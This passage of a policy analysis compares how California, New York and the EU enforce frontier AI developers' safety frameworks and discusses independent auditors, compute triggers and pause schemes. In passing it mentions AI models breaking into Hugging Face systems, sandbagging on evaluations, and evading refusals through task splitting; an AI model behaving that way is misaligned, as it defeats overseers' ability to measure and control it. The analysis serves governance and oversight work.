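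Under the rules described so far, the developer still judges itself. The larger difference is that since August 2026 the AI Act has let the Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough to establish compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with \$20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is \$600 million, which is 600 times the most California can seek for one violation.

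| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to have a framework | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations with revenue over \$500 million | The same, for models in New York | Code signatories whose models pose systemic risk, by default those above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must justify them |
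| Duty to follow the framework | Yes, by statute | Yes, by statute | Yes, under the Code; the AI Act separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| False statements | Illegal unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same | The Commission can fine developers for misleading answers to its information requests |
| Amendments | Publish with a justification within 30 days | The same | Keep a changelog; give the AI Office the text within five business days |
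| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office handles disclosure filings | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | \$1 million per violation | \$1 million, then \$3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the authority review whether a framework exists? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it review whether the developer followed it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of checking compliance with the Act |
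| Can it review whether a threshold finding was right? | Only indirectly, through the ban on false statements | Only indirectly, in the same way | Yes, in effect: it can evaluate the model and demand that the developer reduce the risk |

The last row needs qualifying. The Commission formally decides whether a company has met its duties under the Act, not whether a model has reached the company's own tier. Under the Code's terms, a signatory's adherence to it is not conclusive evidence that the signatory has met those duties. A developer can therefore follow its framework, find in good faith that the risk is acceptable, and still be found in breach of the Act. The same developer would probably be safe in California. The Commission's powers are only months old, though, and it may lack the staff to test frontier models well, even though it has the authority to test them.

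### The reward for promising less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules too vague to break. Suppose two developers' models both score 60 on a test of dangerous capability. The first developer's framework requires stronger safeguards above 50, so if it does not add them, the Attorney General can prove a breach with two documents. The second developer's framework calls for senior staff to consider all the evidence and apply appropriate safeguards. If they meet, consider the score, and decide that nothing more is necessary, the developer has followed its framework.

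The first developer made the more useful promise and took on nearly all of the legal risk, which its lawyers will notice. In the inequality, a precise threshold raises $q$, the chance that someone can prove a breach, and the developer can lower $q$ just by editing the text. Even a company acting in good faith may hesitate to commit to an ambitious target if missing it is illegal, though it would happily publish the same target as a public goal.

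Changes to SB 53 during drafting made this problem worse. The July version required developers to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail" and to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Legislators removed both requirements, along with a duty for any company deploying a catastrophically risky model to publish its reasons for doing so. In their letter, the trade groups thank legislators for reducing the level of detail.

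There is some evidence that companies are separating what they promise from what the law can enforce. OpenAI, for example, has a separate framework for its legal obligations, although this does not show that it weakened anything in response to SB 53, and its Preparedness Framework is still public. The dispute over the first alleged breach of SB 53, which also involved OpenAI, was about how to interpret the wording of the company's framework.

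A developer can also escape the duty by amending its framework. If it expects its next model to cross a threshold, it can raise the threshold first and publish a justification within the month. If Anthropic's five revisions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026 had been changes to an SB 53 framework, the statute would have required Anthropic to explain the material ones but would not have prevented any of them. A change cannot excuse an earlier violation, and a dishonest explanation could be a violation too, but a developer could legally raise a threshold and honestly explain that the old one had become too expensive.

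Supporters can reply that a weak public framework is better than a strong one that nobody has to follow. Critics can compare frameworks, journalists can ask why one company's threshold is higher than another's, and legislators can later require what the best companies already do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and the law's supporters see it as a first step. The EU's Code includes a version of this process, since a vague framework may no longer count as state of the art if several developers adopt precise thresholds.

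This is a good argument for publication, but it depends on legislators later tightening the rules, and so far they have mostly loosened them before passing them. California dropped a plan for annual audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from \$10 million to \$1 million. New York's final act also has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to which models and developers the law covers, but it has no mandate to propose minimum thresholds. New York's office has broader powers, because it can make rules and must recommend changes to the act in annual reports from 2028.

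For now, the duty is most useful for enforcing promises about procedure. A court can establish whether a company ran a test, consulted an outside expert or published a report on time. It will have much more trouble enforcing a promise to act once the company judges a risk to be serious. To strengthen this approach, a state could start by requiring frameworks to specify the tests, which scores matter and who must see them, while letting the developer set the threshold values.

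### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for stricter regulation than SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for *Fortune* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, so that developers would catch incidents such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

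These duties would differ from most of those in SB 53 because the state would write part of the rule. A developer would have to monitor a model whether or not it thought the model had reached a threshold, and could not remove the duty by rewriting its framework. But the proposal would not let anyone overrule the developer's finding about what the model can do.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told *Fortune* that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI made nearly the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. It is reasonable to suspect that the new duties would favor large firms, but SB 53 currently doesn't require a framework from start-ups with less than \$500 million in revenue, so the duties would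 burden small rivals only if California applied them more widely. The burden would be heaviest for rivals just above \$500 million. Kimura thought the request could both help OpenAI and be necessary for safety.

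## The case for an independent assessor

In California and New York, a developer's finding about its own model stands unless the state can show that the finding was dishonest or unreasonable. Supporters of independent assessment think this does not solve the main problem, because a developer can still avoid a duty by never finding that its model has met the threshold that triggers it. They think a threshold binds a company only if someone else can decide whether it has been met.

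The argument for an independent assessor starts from the developer's stake in the result. Karnofsky described heavy pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see the same conflict across the industry, where safety teams face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work.

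An assessor also makes a breach easier to prove. In the invented example used earlier, with no damage to reputation, a delay worth \$1 billion called for a penalty $L$ above \$10 billion, because the chances of detection and proof were only 50% and 20%. If an assessor with good access raised both chances to 90%, the developer would comply once

$$L > \frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{0.9 \times 0.9} \approx \$1.23\text{ billion}.$$

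The necessary penalty falls by almost 90%, but it is still more than a thousand times the most that California can seek for one violation. An assessor can make a breach provable without making it expensive, so much depends on what happens after the assessor reports.

An independent assessor has less reason than the developer to resolve every doubt in favour of a launch, but would not make a vague threshold any clearer. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold would be as open to interpretation for an outsider as it is for OpenAI, and two honest assessors might disagree about the same model.

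### Testing, reviewing, checking and deciding

"External audit" can refer to several kinds of work. Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and it finds in its own tests that a new model falls just short of that ability. An outside assessor could do four jobs.

An independent assessor could run its own tests and report what the model was able to do. It could review the developer's tests by repeating some of them and asking whether they measure real break-ins or only puzzle-solving. It could check compliance, meaning whether the developer ran the tests its framework calls for and took the results to the right people. Or it could decide whether the model is over the threshold, so that its finding starts the delay even if the developer disagrees.

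Doing one of these jobs well does not ensure that the others are done well. A developer can comply fully with a framework that requires poor tests, and an assessor can run excellent tests, get alarming results, and have nobody to report them to except the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, focuses mainly on testing and review. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outsiders who confirm a developer's results, outsiders who investigate the same question with their own methods, and specialists who help the developer design internal tests. Confirmation is most useful close to a threshold. If a developer reports that its model falls narrowly short of a dangerous capability, an assessor can rerun those tests. Reruns often reveal mistakes in the original testing or show that a small change to the prompt changes the score.

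The Forum holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". It argues that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go.

Hardly anyone disputes that outside assessment complements a developer's internal safety work, and Brundage and colleagues also describe auditing this way. The disagreement is about what happens when the assessor and the developer reach different conclusions. If the assessor's job is to improve the developer's evidence, it makes sense for the developer to weigh the outside result with its other evidence. But a developer with a strong reason to prefer one answer can explain away an outsider's test as easily as its own.

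In most existing arrangements, the assessor does not decide anything. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. In each case the developer still decided whether to release the model, as Anthropic does when outsiders comment on its Risk Reports.

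The European Commission comes closest to deciding whether a threshold has been met, because it can restrict a model after an evaluation. Among private agreements, the October 2025 version of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI required an expert panel to verify any declaration that artificial general intelligence had been achieved.

### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for checking compliance. It breaks a review into six questions and suggests three sets of answers, which a company can mix.

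| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | A Big Four firm with a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| What can reviewers see? | High-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also records of internal procedures, and interviews with staff | Also daily operations and technical evidence, such as test results and system logs |
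| What do they measure against? | The wording of the framework | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for governments, large customers and industry bodies | A public summary, with a fuller private version for the same groups |
| Does non-compliance delay anything? | No | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until the company complies in a broader set of key areas |
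| When do reviews happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A reviewer cannot easily give a pass or a fail to a framework's promise that a safety case, the written argument that the model is safe enough, will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues would turn that promise into controls with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, whether it reviews the likely threats every quarter, and whether it holds a meeting about the safety case after each release. The reviewer would then test a random selection of the controls.

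This partly solves the problem of frameworks too vague to enforce, but the company or its contractor writes the controls, so a lax company could choose easy ones. Homewood and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to list any commitments too vague to check, which would at least make the vagueness embarrassing.

The proposal is more lenient about delay. Before the review, the company would choose its key areas and the actions it would delay if it failed in them, such as training a model, using it internally or releasing it. One suggested key area is the process for determining whether a model has reached a threshold, so a company could promise not to release anything until it had fixed that process. But the proposal also lets the company delay only for the findings it agrees with. It discusses a stricter option, under which the company would wait until it complied in every area, but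 excludes this from even the comprehensive version because it would be costly and give the company little flexibility.

The company therefore keeps the final say throughout, which is hard to avoid in the kind of voluntary review that Homewood and colleagues set out to design. Their reviewers could confirm that the right committee met and considered the right evidence before finding that the model fell short of the threshold, but they would not judge whether that finding was correct.

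Reviews could still change how companies behave. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Credible published reviews would also give OpenAI and Anthropic some of the information they need to apply the commitments that each has made conditional on what competitors do.

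SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework, so a reviewer's written finding that it had not would be excellent evidence for the Attorney General. That would help enforcement, but it also gives the company a reason not to commission the review. Homewood and colleagues note that a review can also expose a company to negligence claims if it shows that the company knew about a harm and did not respond. They say an advantage of using law firms is that lawyer-client privilege may protect the findings. Privilege helps the client but not the public, because privileged findings never reach anybody with the power to act on them.

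Annual reviews may also come too late. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, so a reviewer at the end of the year would have to compare each decision with the version in force at the time. A review before each major release would be more useful, because the company could still hold the model back. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist such reviews for the same reason.

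### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against regulations and industry standards. Because audits vary greatly in depth, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much trust an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can catch | What they still take on trust | Estimated cost |
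|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Most of what the company tells them | \$300,000–\$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of computing use and of decisions, and staff from several departments | Careless practices, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | \$1 million or more |
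| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, its training data, and any decision or process in the company | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

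The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, though heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027. The standard for AAL-4 comes from arms control, because a government might one day need that much confidence to rely on a rival country's promises.

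AAL-1 is probably too shallow for a disputed threshold. An auditor who has a few weeks and standard tests may miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and such a miss matters most when a model is close to a threshold. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys.

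This would catch much of what worried Karnofsky, who was describing pressure rather than fraud. But a company that hid a whole model could still pass at AAL-2, and some thresholds concern models the public never sees. A developer could well first cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research with a model it used only internally.

An audit can also be accurate about the model it examined but misleading about the company, and Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The auditor may examine a well-behaved flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company. The company may give a model a new tool or relax one of its filters after testing ends. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may help with them as part of a larger system that breaks the task into harmless-looking pieces. The paper therefore recommends that each certification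 list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. The developer could then no longer rely on an outdated finding that its model was below the threshold.

The assurance levels describe how much to believe an auditor, not how much power the auditor has. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost certain that a model had crossed a threshold and still have no power to delay it. Brundage and colleagues mostly expect pressure to come from people who rely on the audit: customers who prefer audited products, insurers who offer better terms, and governments that require audits before they buy. This should work reasonably well for harms to customers, but it seems less likely to work for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have bought the product or read the report.

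One of the paper's smaller proposals is that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses them access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. If a developer judges its own threshold, this rule would count withheld evidence against the developer. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, by contrast, the company has no duty to delay if evidence about its lead is missing.

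### Who hires the assessor

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could see how a finding develops and what is left out of the final report, details a visiting auditor might miss. But if the company pays the evaluator and can dismiss it, the evaluator has a reason to keep quiet. If the evaluator reports only to management, no one else may learn of its objections. An embedded evaluator would help enforcement most if someone other than the company paid it and it could take disagreements to the board or a regulator.

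Seventeen days later, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to set up internal controls over its models, have an internal team check them, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The accord is voluntary. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it.

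Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". The company designs the controls, so it largely decides what they are intended to do. This is a compliance check, and the four commitments contain no capability threshold and no duty to delay. If the auditor reports a failure, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company finds its own auditor, and nothing in the four commitments prevents it from replacing one it dislikes.

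Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out other gaps in the accord, which does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify that they work, or accept an assignment too narrow to cover the serious risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter rules about qualifications, but the gaps are real. In Desai's hypothetical case, an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity flaw and the developer then decides whether to restrict the release. Better rules for auditors would improve the evidence behind that decision, but the developer would still make it.

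At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its external auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by that date. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards on the controls they will check. An auditor might help write those standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own work, which is the kind of conflict Desai describes.

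State legislators have considered giving the government more influence over who does the assessing. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A developer that received an adverse finding would have lost that protection but could still have released its model. If several bodies qualified, a developer could have looked for the most lenient. The 2025 draft of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published their names and taken reports of misconduct, but it would not have required any developer to hire an auditor.

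Paying an auditor independently is harder than selecting one independently. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. Experiments with environmental auditors give some support to this concern. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. With so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor might struggle to stay below such a limit. Brundage and colleagues want the money to come from somewhere other than the audited company from AAL-3 upwards, and ask for progress on alternative ways of paying by the end of 2026.

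Two arrangements described earlier look stronger in how reviewers are chosen, because the people under review do not fully control the choice. The European Commission can appoint its own experts, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve Anthropic's outside reviewers.

### Secrecy, cost and the supply of assessors

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about outside assessors, who may learn how a company protects its model weights or see test results that would help somebody build a weapon. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The Frontier Model Forum thinks assessors should receive only the minimum information they need.

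The usual reply is that banks, cloud providers and defence contractors already admit outside reviewers. A company can log every file a reviewer reads, keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, and divide the work so that no single reviewer sees everything. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments that let auditors test a model without copying it or revealing the tests to the company. OpenMined, which develops such tools, has tried them with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

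These precautions seem adequate for documents, interviews and ordinary testing, but there is less evidence that they are adequate for the full access to model weights that AAL-3 requires. A company can also use the confidentiality agreement that protects its weights to protect itself from embarrassment. Employees may withhold information from a reviewer if they fear retaliation or think that sharing it would break their contracts. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may disclose.

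The fees look manageable. A \$1 million audit at AAL-2 would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above SB 53's \$500 million line, and far less for the leading companies. The burden would be greater for smaller developers, because some costs, such as management time and legal advice, do not shrink with the company. Homewood and colleagues recommend that they start with a minimalist review and do an internal one beforehand to find the obvious problems. For a large developer, the main expense is a launch delayed by a finding, and a more efficient audit cannot remove that expense because it is what makes the finding matter.

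The shortage of competent assessors is the most serious practical objection. Homewood and colleagues compared the candidates and found that no type of organisation met every requirement. The Big Four accounting firms know how to conduct compliance reviews and handle secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had no experience of compliance reviews and have small staffs. Homewood and colleagues propose combining the two, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole review. Brundage and colleagues would add a system of accreditation and an official body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron, which also had an outside auditor.

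A combined team can probably handle compliance. An experienced accountant can establish whether a company ran a test and sent the results to its board. Deciding whether a model can attack a hardened network takes much rarer skills, and many of the people who have them own shares in the companies they would be judging. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and make everyone else disclose their holdings. They would not exclude everyone who owns shares, since too few qualified people would be left.

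Governments could employ some of these experts themselves, and their institutes already test models, but according to the paper, most governments probably can't hire and keep enough experts. Building up the supply will take years, but the signatories of the White House accord gave themselves 28 days from the December meeting to hire their auditors.

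## The case for outside triggers and fixed escalation rules

Under the White House accord, auditors will report to a committee of the developer's board, and the developer will decide what to do about the reports. People who favour outside triggers want the developer's opinion to carry no weight in that decision. A duty would begin even if the developer believed its model was safe, and that belief alone would not end the duty.

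An agreement can rely less on the developer's judgment by using a proxy trigger, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It can also let a regulator or an industry body decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Finally, it can specify in advance what happens while people still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, as they usually will.

### Triggers that anyone can check

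Governments and insurers already use proxy triggers in catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money, earn a high rate of interest, and lose some or all of the money if a disaster strikes. Counting the damage takes months and can lead to disputes, so many bonds pay out when a physical measurement, such as a hurricane's air pressure inside a marked area, passes a set value. Jamaica had a \$150 million bond of this kind when Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024. Beryl did serious damage, but the air pressure did not fall far enough in the marked areas, and Jamaica received nothing. Insurers call this gap between the measurement and the real loss basis risk. Hurricane Melissa met the conditions in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full sum.

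Drug companies use an outside decision as the trigger instead of a measurement. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another \$9 a share if the US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs by set dates. The buyer's own opinion of the drugs didn't matter. But the agency approved one of them about five weeks after its deadline, and the shareholders got nothing. They accused the company of being too slow in seeking approval, which it denied. Anyone could verify whether the trigger had been met, but the company that would have to pay had a lot of control over when it happened.

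An AI developer could do the same with a named test by delaying it. Each of the usual proxies has a similar weakness.

| Trigger | How an outsider can verify it | How it can miss the danger | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a set amount | Records of chips, electricity and cloud use | Better methods reach the same capability with less compute | Split the work into several runs, or move computing from training to use |
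| A date, such as every six months | A calendar | Capability may jump between dates | Rush a release out before the date |
| A reported incident | Reports from victims, staff or the developer | The harm has already begun | Keep quiet, or call the incident minor |
| A score on a named test | Repeat the test | The test may measure something easier than the real danger | Delay the test, or try less hard to get a high score |

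Triggers that are easier to verify tend to track danger less closely. Nobody can dispute whether a date has passed, but the date has nothing to do with what a model can do. A good test of whether a model can break into defended networks measures danger much more directly, but two competent testers may get different scores.

Compute sits somewhere in the middle, and it gets worse with age. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations to reach today would take

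$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations in two years. California's line of $10^{26}$ would miss it by a wide margin, and the EU's line of $10^{25}$ would only just catch it.

Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a legislative proposal released in June 2026 alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, the company would start with compute thresholds, review them at least once a year, and eventually replace them with capability thresholds. Capability thresholds would track the danger more closely, but they would also bring back the argument over who measures capability.

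Proposals for international agreements focus on compute and hardware because governments that distrust each other can only enforce limits on things they can see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares AI with nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. The later SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. A model's capability, like an underground test, is difficult for other countries to observe. Chips are physical goods and large data centres are hard to hide, so a rival can at least estimate how much computing power a country has.

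A limit on training would also need some way to check what the chips are doing, because from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare such verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop them together.

A proxy's errors do much less damage when it only triggers an investigation. If passing a compute threshold means that an outsider has to test the model within a month, a false alarm delays the developer by a month at most. The threshold has to be nearly perfect if passing it forces the developer to stop indefinitely.

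### An authority that can overrule the developer

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied.

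The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* cites media reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. It suggests that the most likely basis is the 2018 statute governing exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The statute lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but they had never sent one this broad.

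The government was apparently worried about ways to jailbreak the models. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The two disagreed about how dangerous the models were, and the developer's opinion had no effect on the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that the models stayed off for several weeks.

The order shows how quickly an outside authority can act, but it was a poor way to enforce a threshold. Anthropic could not have prepared for a rule that nobody had published, and the public could not check whether the government would treat a rival the same way. Just Security reports speculation that officials singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding", but in its statement, quoted in DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend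 Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would choose benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

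Under this plan, the developer would not set the threshold or decide the result. Hassabis would have the body update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", though he does not say what evidence would make it necessary.

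Hassabis's plan reviews models before release, so a company that used a dangerous model only to build its successor would not have to submit that model. The plan also relies on companies wanting the prestige of the frontier label. That may work while the label brings only recommendations and a voluntary review, but it might work less well once the label can delay a launch.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two former government AI officials and a policy researcher, note a Bloomberg report that, three days after Hassabis published his plan, the White House was reviewing a similar one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's call for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block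 releases from its first day. A voluntary start would give the testers time to improve, but the developer would still make the final decision during that time.

### Pausing together

An authority that stops one developer leaves its rivals free to continue. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which one developer's failed test also affects the others. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes it as a sequence:

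1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
5. Developers resume once they meet safety thresholds that they defined beforehand.

Pausing rivals' similar models whenever a developer reports a failure would remove much of the commercial penalty for honest reporting. The developer would still lose time, but so would its closest rivals. This would also address Anthropic's complaint that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. Deciding which models are similar enough to pause would be hard, because a rival can always point to some difference.

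In the loosest version of a pausing scheme, each company decides whether to pause, and public pressure is the only sanction. There is little reason to expect much from that pressure, since an open letter in 2023 asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months and none did. In a firmer version, the developers sign an agreement with each other. In another, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when they must pause. In the regulated version, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

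Antitrust law makes the middle versions risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But when rivals agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering any justification, and a joint pause looks a lot like that kind of agreement. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

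Courts may not accept safety as a defence. A society of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI may be different because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state officials who can sue whatever the federal government's position.

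Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failure still restricts another's output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by saying publicly that they would apply the rule of reason to genuine safety work, as Lawfare has suggested. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, surveys other reforms, including legislation. A law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would remove most of the problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

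### An illustrative escalation clause

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The illustrative clause below is an attempt to do that for a single developer. No company has signed anything like it, and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose a clause sets its threshold at an AI system's ability to break into 20% of well-defended computer networks without human help. The developer signs the clause with a public authority, which appoints and pays the assessor. No rival developer is a party, so the clause avoids the most serious antitrust problems.

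1. **Warning level.** The clause applies when a training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations ends or has lasted six months. It also applies if anyone reports that the model has broken into an outside system, or if the model breaks into 5% of the networks in the developer's own tests.
2. **Notice.** The developer must tell the authority within three days and hand over its test results.
3. **Standstill.** The developer may not release the model, train it further or use it to build a successor. Safety work may continue. The assessor has 30 days to decide.
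4. **Default.** The assessor has the model attack 50 networks that the developer has never seen. The clause treats the threshold as reached unless the model breaks into five or fewer. It does the same if the developer withholds access or if the assessor runs out of time. The standstill then continues until the assessor confirms that the developer has added a list of agreed safeguards.
5. **Appeal.** The developer has five days to appeal to three outside experts, who may order more tests and have 20 days to rule. The standstill remains in force.
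6. **Escrow.** The developer has deposited \$1.25 billion with a bank. If it breaks the standstill, the authority certifies the breach and the bank pays the money into a public fund.

Changes to the clause apply only to models that the developer has not yet begun to train.

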